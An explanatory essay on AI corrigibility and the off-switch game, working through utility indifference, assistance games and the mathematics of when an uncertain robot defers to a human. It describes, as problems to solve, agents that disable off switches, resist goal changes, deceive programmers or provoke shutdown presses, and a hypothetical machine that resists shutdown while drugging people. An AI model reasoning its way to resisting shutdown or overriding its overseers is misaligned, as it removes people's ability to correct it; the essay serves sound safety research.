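# How a robot's uncertainty about human preferences affects whether it accepts correction and whether it stays useful

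## The problem and the terms needed to state it

AI safety researchers would like artificial agents to be corrigible. A corrigible agent accepts correction, which means it lets people stop or change it and does nothing to prevent them. Much of the theory concerns one small decision. A household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers when its owner notices and reaches for the off switch. The robot can act before she reaches the switch, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide. Its choice depends on its goal and on what it believes about her.

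### A fixed goal gives a reason to avoid the switch

The formal models mostly treat the robot as an expected-utility maximiser. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is according to some goal. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

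Suppose that a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee. Its utility is 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is a 20% chance that the owner will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If disabling the switch makes delivery certain but causes a delay that lowers utility by 0.5, disabling it has an expected utility of 9.5, so the robot disables it. This calculation gives survival no value of its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the reasoning with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which comes from Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors.

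The same problem arises when people try to change an agent's goal rather than shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that pursues one goal and learns that its programmers meant to give it another. Learning this does not by itself make the agent accept the change, because it still ranks outcomes by its current goal, and a future in which it pursues a different one usually ranks low. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the change, and possibly to deceive the people who want to make it.

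This argument depends on the size of the incentives. The coffee robot would leave the switch alone if disabling it lost the robot more than 2 points. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation and goal-preservation among the intermediate aims that many different final goals share, but allows for exceptions where other agents react to what an agent wants. For instance, an agent might benefit from rewriting its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then deal with it. Simple programs also stop when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues see the problem in agents capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code or persuading the programmers not to press the button.

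### The 2015 requirements

The same paper introduced the term "corrigible" in this sense and listed what such an agent must do. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself, and it ensures that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

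That is a lot to formalise at once, so the paper works on a smaller piece, the shutdown problem. The agent acts; the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone; the agent sees which, and acts again. The task is to write a utility function under which the agent

1. shuts down if the programmers press the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent a press,
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way,
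4. has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands,
5. and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The list is still in use: Nayebi (2026) restates the five conditions as a definition of corrigibility.

### Indifference, and why it stops at neutral

An obvious construction gives the agent two utility functions, one for normal operation and one that rewards shutting down, and the button selects between them. The difficulty is in setting the reward for shutting down. Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 points for a delivery. If it gets 2 points for shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it gets 50, it gains by getting someone to press the button, and if it can't reach the button itself, it may do something harmful so that its alarmed programmers will press it. The third condition is meant to rule this out. A reward of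 exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while normal operation remains worth 10. If normal operation becomes worth more, for example because the agent wins the lottery, the agent again has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Indifference is a way to keep the balance as circumstances change. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, where the motivating picture is an AI whose overseer sits with a finger on a detonator, and the aim is an AI that does not care whether the detonator goes off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the shutdown utility comes with a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a. Write N for the normal utility, S for the shutdown utility and E for an expected value:

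f(a) = E[N, given a and no press] − E[S, given a and a press]

The N term compensates the agent for everything it would have expected to achieve had nobody pressed. The S term cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. With f added to S, the agent's expected utility after a press equals its expected utility without one, whatever it did first. The probability of a press therefore does not affect its calculations, and it will not give up any amount of N, however small, to make a press less likely. It still shuts down when the press comes, because f is fixed by then and only S ranks the remaining options.

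The cancellation removes the agent's incentive to keep the button working as well as its incentive to avoid a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines halt on command takes any extra effort, the agent skips it, however badly the result scores under S, because the correction term makes up the difference. This breaks the fourth condition. The construction also rewards an agent for arranging a press whenever it gets bad news. At best, then, indifference produces a robot that is neutral about its switch and has no reason to protect or repair it.

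The indifferent robot also isn't designed to use what the owner knows, even though her hand on the switch may be excellent evidence that the box should stay where it is.

### A goal that the robot does not know

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) describes an alternative to indifference, in which the robot is uncertain about its utility function and believes that humans know it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their off-switch paper on this idea. Their robot aims to maximize the human's utility, is uncertain what that utility is, and treats the human's actions as evidence about it. It therefore has reason to treat being turned off by its owner differently from being turned off by lightning, because only the owner's choice depends on whether the robot's action was a good idea.

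Uncertainty alone would not give the robot a reason to wait for its owner. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the papers are rubbish and a 20% chance that she needs them. Throwing them out is worth 4 to her in the first case and −10 in the second, so the average is 1.2. If the robot cannot learn anything more, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that the value was 1.2, and it throws the papers out. Uncertainty starts to matter once something can reduce it. The owner's decision can do this, so a robot facing a human who never errs has a reason to wait for her, as the next section shows.

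The general framework behind this is the assistance game, in which two players, a human and a robot, act in a shared environment over a number of steps. The game specifies the environment's possible states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and a discount factor for later rewards. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and learns from watching her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game under the name in its title, often shortened to CIRL. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the current name and traces the idea back to 2014 work on "hidden-goal" decision problems.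 According to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the name changed because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory.

A robot can share a human's reward without copying the human's desires. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself. Its aim remains the human's reward, and it learns what that reward consists of by watching.

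The CIRL paper gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects her to make what she likes best. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If her θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to her while one of each is worth 1.00. She still does better to make one of each, because the robot then makes 50 of each (worth 50 to her) rather than 90 staples (worth 45.9). She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The reward they share leads her to teach and the robot to learn, without instructions to do either.

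### Belief and human error

The off-switch game is a one-round assistance game. The robot proposes an action whose value to the human is U, and being off is worth 0. If the robot defers, it announces the action and waits, and the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The human knows U exactly, but the robot has only a belief about it. That belief is usually a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ, the robot's best estimate of U, and standard deviation σ, the spread around that estimate. The spread reflects only the robot's uncertainty, since the human knows U. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the robot gives a 31% chance that the action is harmful, meaning that U is below 0. With the same mean and σ = 0.5, that chance falls to about 2%. The normal distribution is a convenience, and it would poorly describe the belief about the box of papers, which has two separate possibilities.

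People make mistakes, and the standard way to put this into the model is a noisily rational human. She errs at random, and less often when more is at stake:

P(allow) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β sets how error-prone she is. The formula gives these chances that she lets the action go ahead:

| β | U = −3 | U = −1 | U = 1 | U = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
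| 5 | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% |

As β shrinks towards 0 she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her choice approaches a coin toss. Only the ratio of U to β matters, so with a β of 5 she does little better than chance when the stakes are small but fairly well when they are very large. The corresponding parameter in the CIRL paper, λ, runs the other way, with high values for near-perfect choice. The formula makes the favourable assumption that she is more likely to be right than wrong whenever U is not 0. It also assumes that she errs as readily towards allowing as towards stopping, so it cannot describe an owner who would stop the robot every time because they cannot bear to see anything thrown away.

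### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the robot defers depends on which option it prefers, given its beliefs. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) calls an agent corrigible if, by the agent's own estimate, waiting has at least as high an expected utility as acting immediately or switching itself off. This definition requires much less than the one from 2015. It doesn't cover repairing a broken switch or the agents a robot might build, and in the basic game the robot has no opportunity to mislead anyone.

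Whether a robot's deference is good for the human also depends on the human. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates the agent's obedience from the human's vigilance. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it. Obedience does little for a human who isn't vigilant. The paper's guarantee that the human comes out no worse than neutral on average requires obedience, vigilance and a third condition, that shutting the agent down would not itself leave her below neutral. Without that condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would not ask it to stop. An agent can also benefit the human without being obedient. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it, but still stops whenever it should because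 it has worked out what she really wants.

The μ, σ and β in the robot's calculation are its own assumptions, and if they are wrong, it can reason from them correctly and still do harm. A robot with μ = 4 and σ = 1 puts the chance that throwing out the papers is harmful at about 3 in 100,000. If the box in fact holds the deeds to the house, throwing it out is harmful however low that estimate is. Making the robot less sure does not always help, because it can be uncertain only about the possibilities that its designer included. Soares and colleagues raised this objection to utility uncertainty before the off-switch game was formulated. They imagine a machine that is meant to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what produces it. Its programmers trust that they can always voice their dissatisfaction. The machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better,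 and it resists when the programmers try to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

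## The off-switch game with a human who never errs

In the most favourable case, the robot's beliefs about its owner are sound and she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot then never does worse, on average, by waiting for her decision. It does strictly better by waiting if it thinks its action could either help or harm her.

### The moves and the payoffs

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. (Disabling the switch is one way to do that, and acting before she notices is another.) It can switch itself off. Or it can wait for her decision. Both players receive the same payoff:

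| Robot's move | Payoff if she would switch it off | Payoff if she would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her choice makes a difference only in the middle row.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human cannot simply write down her utility function for the robot, as is usually the case for people who give objectives to complex systems. U depends on facts as well as tastes, so a robot that knew her preferences perfectly might still not know that the deeds to the house are in the box. The game also simplifies by assuming that disabling the switch carries no penalty for the robot, that there is only one human, and that she has no doubts about what the robot plans to do.

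Write π(U) for the chance that she allows an action of value U. A robot that waits gets U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, so waiting has an expected utility of E[π(U)U]. The incentive to defer is that figure minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the robot prefers to wait. If Δ is 0, waiting ties with the best alternative. If Δ is negative, the robot acts at once when E[U] is positive and otherwise switches itself off.

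### Why Δ is never negative

A human who never errs allows the action when U is 0 or more and stops it when U is below 0. So π(U) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. It helps to split the robot's belief into two amounts:

- the expected upside, G, which is the chance that the action is beneficial times its average benefit when it is;
- the expected downside, L, which is the chance that the action is harmful times its average harm when it is.

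Acting at once brings both, so it is worth G − L. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth G, because she lets every beneficial action through and stops every harmful one. Waiting therefore beats acting at once by L and beats switching off by G, and Δ is the smaller of these two margins:

Δ = min(G, L)

Neither amount can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative. If the robot gives some probability to benefit and some to harm, both amounts are above 0 and waiting is better than any other move. This is Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper.

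The box of papers has an 80% chance of a gain of 4 and a 20% chance of a loss of 10, so G is 3.2 and L is 2. Throwing the box out at once is worth 1.2 and waiting is worth 3.2, so the incentive to defer, Δ, is 2. When the robot leans towards acting, as it does here, L is always smaller than G, and Δ equals L, the expected harm that the owner would prevent.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the robot's belief about U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* makes this explicit by reducing that belief to three numbers that are enough to calculate G and L: the chance of a benefit, the average benefit and the average harm.

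The theorem guarantees the sign of Δ but not its size. With a normally distributed belief, Δ comes to:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| μ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| μ = 3 | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as its best estimate moves away from 0. A mean of −3 gives the same figures as a mean of 3, but the robot compares waiting with switching itself off. The robot with μ = 4 and σ = 1, which was nearly sure that the papers were rubbish, has a Δ of about 0.000007. It still prefers to wait, but almost any penalty for waiting, or any doubt about the owner's judgement, would make it act without waiting.

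Wide uncertainty about U gives the robot no incentive to defer if all the values it considers possible are on the same side of 0. A robot that believes the action is worth somewhere between 1 and 100 is very unsure of U, but its Δ is 0. It expects the human to say yes whatever the true value is, so it gains nothing by asking.

### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. As far as it can tell, every value of U from −40 to 60 is equally likely.

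Booking at once is worth 10, the midpoint of that range, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, she approves when U is positive and refuses when it is negative. U has a 60% chance of being positive, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. A refusal is worth 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. The expected downside is also 8, since there is a 40% chance of a loss that averages 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

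If the range instead runs from −60 to 40, booking is worth −10 on average, so a robot that couldn't ask would switch itself off. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, and Δ is again 8. A robot that can ask therefore has no reason to shut itself down while its owner is there to decide.

Neth also considers a more confident robot, with U between −10 and 90. It is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so it still asks, but Δ is only 0.5.

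### The parallel with free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Neth gives a version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent can choose among several options now, or it can learn something first without giving anything up. If it chooses now, it gets the option that is best on average, but if it learns first, it can pick the best option given what it learned. Learning first is never worse on average, because the agent can ignore the information and choose as it would have anyway. It gains whenever the information would change its choice.

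In the hotel example, the robot learns from the human's answer whether U is above or below 0. A "yes" leaves the robot's plan unchanged, while a "no" replaces an average loss of 20 with 0. Since the robot expects a "no" 40% of the time, getting an answer raises its expected utility by 8 (0.4 × 20). The human doesn't need to reveal how much she likes or dislikes the hotel.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell takes the view that the machines he proposes differ from conventional ones mainly in this flow of information about preferences while they are running. He summarizes the off-switch result by writing that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a "non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off and will in general defer to human control. His summary omits a condition on the human that the theorem requires in addition to the robot's uncertainty.

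### A random switch and a certain robot

Suppose a faulty relay replaces the owner and lets the action through with probability p, regardless of U. Waiting is now worth p × E[U]. If E[U] is positive, this is at most E[U], so the robot does at least as well by acting at once. If E[U] is negative, it is at most 0, so the robot does at least as well by switching off. However unsure the robot is about U, waiting can at best tie with the better of the other two moves, as it does when E[U] is positive and p = 1.

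In the hotel example with U from −40 to 60, a relay with p = 0.6 would let the booking through exactly as often as the owner does. Waiting for the relay is worth 6, however, compared with 18 for waiting for her, and Δ falls from 8 to −4. The whole difference arises because her decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues as essentially this version of the game, because the button press in that problem gives the agent no information about whether its action was good. They see the indifference results as the counterpart of the ties.

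The other limiting case keeps the human and removes the uncertainty. Let the robot be certain that the action is worth some number u. The definition of Δ then needs no averaging:

Δ = π(u)u − max(u, 0)

If u is positive, this equals −u(1 − π(u)), the benefit lost when she wrongly stops the action. If u is negative, it equals π(u)u, the harm done when she wrongly allows it. Both are 0 if she is sure to choose correctly and negative otherwise. (The paper's printed equation attaches these two expressions to the wrong signs of U. Read literally, it would give a robot no reason to avoid the switch however badly she chose, which contradicts the corollary that it accompanies.)

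So a robot that is certain of U is at best indifferent about waiting. If it is sure that the booking is worth 10 and thinks that she would approve it 99% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9 and the robot books without asking. By Corollary 1 of the paper, a conventional robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its switch unless it believes that the person holding it never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the robot believes it already knows the right answer and the human can only get in the way.

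### Neth's objection

Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that its assumptions would hold for real AI agents. He argues that a robot unsure of human preferences might still refuse to defer, either because it doesn't value learning or because it doesn't expect to learn what the human actually prefers.

His case about learning starts from the conditions of Good's theorem, which requires the agent to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update by conditionalization, replacing each of its probabilities with the probability given the new evidence. Designers might reasonably want something other than an expected-utility maximiser. Many people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of rational choice that allows this. An agent that follows her theory sometimes turns down free evidence because it might be misleading. Agents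 that use ranges of probabilities instead of single figures can also prefer not to receive evidence.

An agent can also rarely be certain that it will update correctly. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real system would have to approximate it. An advanced agent would probably realise that it is a physical machine whose updating can go wrong. According to Neth, any chance of such a failure, however small, creates some situation in which an expected-utility maximiser should refuse free information.

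This part of the objection is weaker against the theorem itself than it looks. When the human never errs, waiting yields U if U is positive and 0 if it is negative. That is at least as good as acting or switching off for every possible value of U, so the comparison does not depend on how the robot weighs its risks. A robot that focuses on the worst case has even more reason to wait, because the worst result of waiting is 0. The robot also does not need to update its beliefs, because the human decides and the robot carries out her decision. Neth makes much the same distinction in a footnote, which says that aversion to information is a reason not to defer only if the robot hears the human's answer and then makes its own choice. The objection does apply to robots that keep the final choice for themselves, and it could also apply to a robot that doubts whether it would carry out the human's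 decision correctly.

Neth's case about misleading signals denies a premise that the proof cannot do without, that π(U) is exactly 1 for good actions and exactly 0 for bad ones. The robot may mishear a "yes" as a "no". The human may lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. Let ε be the chance that the signal is wrong, and take the confident robot with U between −10 and 90. If she would like the hotel, which has a 90% chance, the robot books it with probability 1 − ε and gains 45 on average. If she would not, the robot books it with probability ε and loses 5 on average. Asking is therefore worth

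0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

and booking at once is worth 40. Asking loses once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, which is the figure that Neth reports. The less confident robot, with U from −40 to 60, would go on asking until about 31% of signals were wrong. But for any error rate above 0, Neth can construct a robot confident enough to stop asking.

This robot satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so it still values information. With ε at 2%, asking and then obeying is worth 39.68. If the robot could hear the answer and then decide, it would book the hotel either way, for an expected 40, because even after a "no" it would put the average value of booking at about 2.8. Good's theorem applies to an agent that can ignore what it learns, but a robot that defers has to obey the answer, so deference parallels free information only while the robot trusts the signal completely.

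One could reply that a robot should overrule a signal that is probably wrong. Neth agrees that this is rational given the robot's own beliefs, and acceptable to people if its initial beliefs are reasonable, but he worries about robots whose initial beliefs are unreasonable. He borrows another example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough in the plan, and slightly doubts that it would understand people's answer, goes ahead without asking. Designers can't easily fix this by building a robot that ignores the possibility of misleading signals, because such a robot would model human psychology poorly and do badly at many tasks.

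Neth argues that misleading signals about preferences are common enough that we shouldn't assume a robot will rarely refuse to defer. Neth adds that even if refusals are rare, a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic.

The arithmetic supports Neth's main point. At an error rate of 2%, the confident robot saves its owner an expected 0.32 by not asking, and she has little reason to object if its beliefs about her are accurate. But she is harmed when those beliefs are wrong and the robot is too sure of them to check. Uncertainty was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Once signals can mislead, designers have to get the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences roughly right, and he sees no reason to think this is any easier.

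## The off-switch game with a human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, with no adult on board, to show why a robot shouldn't defer to just anyone. The car is nearly certain that its task is to drive safely to the school. Its driving might have a fault, but a toddler would struggle to understand the fault, let alone respond to it, so showing the child "a big red off switch" would be irresponsible. This argument rests on the child's limited reasoning, so it doesn't extend to an adult with a physical disability.

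With a perfect human, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. A human who makes mistakes will sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one, so the incentive to defer, Δ, can be negative even when the robot is unsure of the action's utility, U. The robot has to weigh what it could learn from her decision against the damage her mistakes would do.

### The incentive when the belief is normal

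Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper covers a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As before, π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of value U. Write π′ for the slope of π, which is how fast that chance rises as the action gets better. The derivation uses an identity that holds for any normally distributed U:

E[U π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

The left side is the value of waiting. Δ is that value minus the value of the robot's best alternative, which depends on the sign of μ.

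- If μ is 0 or more, the best alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Then Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the chance that she switches the robot off.
- If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. Then Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], and E[π] is the chance that she lets the action go ahead.

Either way, the probability in the formula is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a correction, and the theorem is

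Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| P(correction)

(Their proof sketch attaches the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but the final formula is right.)

The quantity |μ| P(correction) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came just as often but at random. The opposing term, σ²E[π′], equals the covariance between U and π(U) by the same identity, so it measures how closely her permission tracks the value of the action. If she tended to block better actions more often, this term would be negative and the robot would never wait for her.

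A robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2 expects a noisily rational human with β = 1 to stop the action 35% of the time. Random corrections at that rate would lower its expected utility by 0.35. The covariance between the action's utility and the human's probability of allowing it is 0.56, so Δ, the robot's incentive to defer, is about 0.21. With a perfectly rational human, Δ would be 0.40, so the human's mistakes remove roughly half of the incentive.

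For a noisily rational human, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's incentive is therefore weak for two kinds of human. If β is large, her choice depends little on U. If she is almost sure to give the same answer whatever the robot proposes, π(1 − π) is close to 0, and the robot learns almost nothing by asking her. As β shrinks to 0, the slope concentrates at the point where U changes sign, and the formula reduces to the result for a perfect human, min(G, L), the smaller of the expected upside and downside.

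### The exact boundary

Theorem 2 still requires the robot to work out two averages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the line where Δ = 0 without giving a formula for it. Agrawal and colleagues found one on the way to their results about several robots. With a normal belief and a noisily rational human, the robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

and Δ is exactly 0 when the two sides are equal.

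The proof starts with μ ≥ 0, where waiting competes with acting at once. The difference between them is

Δ = −E[U(1 − π(U))] = −E[U/(1 + exp(U/β))]

The fraction inside the average splits into two factors:

U/(1 + exp(U/β)) = exp(−U/(2β)) × W(U), where W(U) = U/(exp(U/(2β)) + exp(−U/(2β)))

Multiplying a normal density by exp(−U/(2β)) produces, up to a positive constant, another normal density with the same σ and a mean lower by σ²/(2β). So Δ has the opposite sign to the average of W over a normal distribution with mean μ − σ²/(2β). W is an odd function, meaning that W(−U) = −W(U), and it is positive for positive U, so its average has the same sign as the distribution's mean. Δ is therefore positive when μ is below σ²/(2β), zero when they are equal, and negative when μ is above σ²/(2β).

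Negative values of μ don't require a separate calculation if the human errs equally in both directions. Changing the sign of every possible value of U swaps the roles of acting and switching off, and under that condition Δ stays the same. A robot that would have acted without asking instead switches itself off without asking.

For a robot with μ = 10, the boundary works out as follows:

| β | Chance that she wrongly stops an action worth 10 | Smallest σ at which the robot defers | Robot's estimate of the chance of harm at that σ |
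|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.03% | 5 | 2% |
| 5 | 12% | 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 38% | 20 | 31% |
| 80 | 47% | 40 | 40% |

Each time β quadruples, the σ the robot needs doubles. A robot with μ = 0 has no preference between acting and switching off, so it loses nothing when the human corrects it, and it waits for her however large β is.

Suppose the toddler's car has a belief about the value of driving on with a mean of 10 and a σ of 3. It will then wait for a passenger whose β is 0.45 or less, so it drives on with a toddler whose β is 20 but lets an adult whose β is 0.25 stop it. The boundary gives only the sign of Δ. Δ can't be larger than the expected downside of driving on, which is about 0.0003, so the car has almost no incentive to wait even for the adult.

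The formula also assumes that the toddler makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, so a sufficiently uncertain car would let her decide whatever her β is. A real toddler is probably no better at judging whether the car might crash than whether it has taken a wrong turn.

### Any belief and other patterns of error

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* drops both the normal belief and the noisily rational formula because it considers neither a natural assumption in most cases. Instead, it models a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who may have the wrong goal. With some probability she maximises her true utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative. Because she has only two options, choosing the worse one is the same as choosing correctly for reversed preferences. She and the robot want the same outcome if she has her true goal, but if her goal is reversed, they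 play a zero-sum game in which her gain is the robot's loss. The robot doesn't know which game it is in.

The paper reduces the robot's choice to five numbers. Three describe its belief about U and determine the expected upside G and the expected downside L. The other two are the probability r₊ that she decides correctly when the action is good and the probability r₋ that she decides correctly when it is bad. Acting at once is still worth G − L and switching off is still worth 0, but waiting is now worth

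r₊G − (1 − r₋)L

The value of waiting minus the value of acting is r₋L − (1 − r₊)G, so waiting is better than acting when the expected harm she prevents, r₋L, exceeds the expected good she blocks, (1 − r₊)G. Similarly, waiting is better than switching off when the expected good she allows exceeds the expected harm she allows.

(The printed theorem has a slip in the value of waiting, where it counts harm when she is right about a bad action instead of when she is wrong. The corollary that compares waiting with acting has another. Read literally, it would never let a robot prefer to act at once, however poor the human's judgement.)

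In the hotel example, where U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8. Suppose the owner is right with the same probability r whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking her beats booking at once if 8r > 18(1 − r), so r has to be above 18/26, or about 69%. This matches Neth's version, where asking is better for the same robot if fewer than about 31% of signals are wrong, because the payoff is the same whether the owner gives the wrong answer or the robot mishears the right one.

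By the same rule, an owner who refuses too often reduces the benefit of asking more than one who approves too often, because this robot expects more good than harm from booking. A cautious owner who catches 95% of the bad bookings but approves only 60% of the good ones averts 7.6 of expected harm and blocks 7.2 of expected good, so the robot gains only 0.4 by asking her. An easygoing owner who catches 60% of the bad bookings and approves 95% of the good ones averts 4.8 of expected harm and blocks 0.9 of expected good, so the robot gains 3.9.

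The paper's claim that five numbers are enough for any error pattern that depends on U is too strong. The calculation multiplies the average benefit by the chance that the human is right about a good action, which is correct only if that chance doesn't depend on how good the action is. A noisily rational human breaks this condition because she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. With the earlier robot (μ = 1, σ = 2), a human with β = 1 is right about 82% of the good actions and 74% of the bad ones. The five numbers give Δ = 0.04, but the true value is 0.21.

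The rule still holds if accuracy is weighted by what is at stake. Let r₊ be the share of the expected upside that she lets through, and r₋ the share of the expected downside that she blocks. In the same example these are 91% and 85%, and the formula gives 0.21. With these definitions, the comparison of harm averted with good blocked is exact for every belief and every pattern of error.

### The downside matters more than the spread

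If she has the same accuracy r for good and bad actions, the rule takes a simpler form. Suppose that μ is positive, so that the robot's alternative to waiting is to act. It should wait when

rL > (1 − r)G

Since μ = G − L, replace G with L + μ and collect the terms in L:

(2r − 1)L > (1 − r)μ

When r is one half or less, the left side is 0 or negative, so the robot never waits, however uncertain it is. This includes the case of a toddler who presses the switch at random. When r is above one half, the robot waits only if the expected downside, L, is large enough relative to μ. L has to be more than one eighth of μ if the human is 90% accurate, three quarters of μ at 70%, and twice μ at 60%.

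The standard deviation of U does not appear in this condition. In the hotel example, the benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. Suppose instead that a booking the owner likes is worth 10 nine times out of ten and 210 the tenth time. The average benefit is still 30, and the losses are unchanged. The standard deviation rises from 29 to 53, but μ and L stay the same, so the robot still needs an owner who is right more than 69% of the time. If all the original benefits double instead, the standard deviation rises to 48 and the required accuracy rises to 82%. The robot is then less sure of U but also less willing to ask, because the owner's mistaken refusals lose larger benefits.

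This is hard to see with a normal belief, because a larger σ widens both sides and always raises L. With μ = 10 and σ = 10, L is 0.83, and the robot waits only for someone who is right more than 93% of the time. With σ = 20, L is about 4, and the threshold falls to 78%.

The spread of possible benefits can affect Δ slightly if the human's accuracy depends on the stakes. A noisily rational owner with β = 20 would almost never refuse a hotel worth 210 to her. When the benefits change from an even spread to the mixture of 10 and 210, she blocks less expected good, and Δ rises from about 3.7 to 4.2. However, when μ is positive, Δ is the harm averted minus the good blocked, and she can't avert more harm than the robot expects. So Δ is never larger than L, for any belief and any human.

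### A human of unknown accuracy

In practice a robot may know little about the person it works for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robot policies that are robust to a whole class of human policies, and the downside condition solves a simple case. Suppose that all the robot knows is that r is at least some minimum m above one half. As r rises, she averts more harm and blocks less good, so the person with accuracy m is the least favourable one in the class. If μ is positive, deferring is at least as good as acting for everyone in the class if and only if

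(2m − 1)L ≥ (1 − m)μ

For the hotel, with L = 8 and μ = 10, the condition holds when m is at least 18/26. The same condition applies to a robot with a negative μ, with G in place of L and |μ| in place of μ, because the robot risks missing a benefit by switching itself off.

Her accuracy may also vary with U, provided that it never falls below m. A noisily rational human doesn't qualify then, since her accuracy falls to 50% as U approaches 0. She does qualify if accuracy is weighted by stakes and both shares are at least m. Few of her mistakes matter much, and a test based only on the decisions where she is least accurate would exclude her because of errors that lose almost no utility.

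A robot that assigns probabilities to different values of r doesn't have to meet the demanding standard of being right for everyone in the class. The value of waiting is linear in r, so only the robot's average estimate of r matters, as long as the owner's accuracy is unrelated to U. Suppose the robot thinks her accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. The average is 75%, which is above 69%, so it asks her about the hotel. Asking is the right choice on average, but for about 38% of the owners it might have, those with accuracy below 69%, booking at once would have had the higher expected value.

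### Learning the belief from her choices

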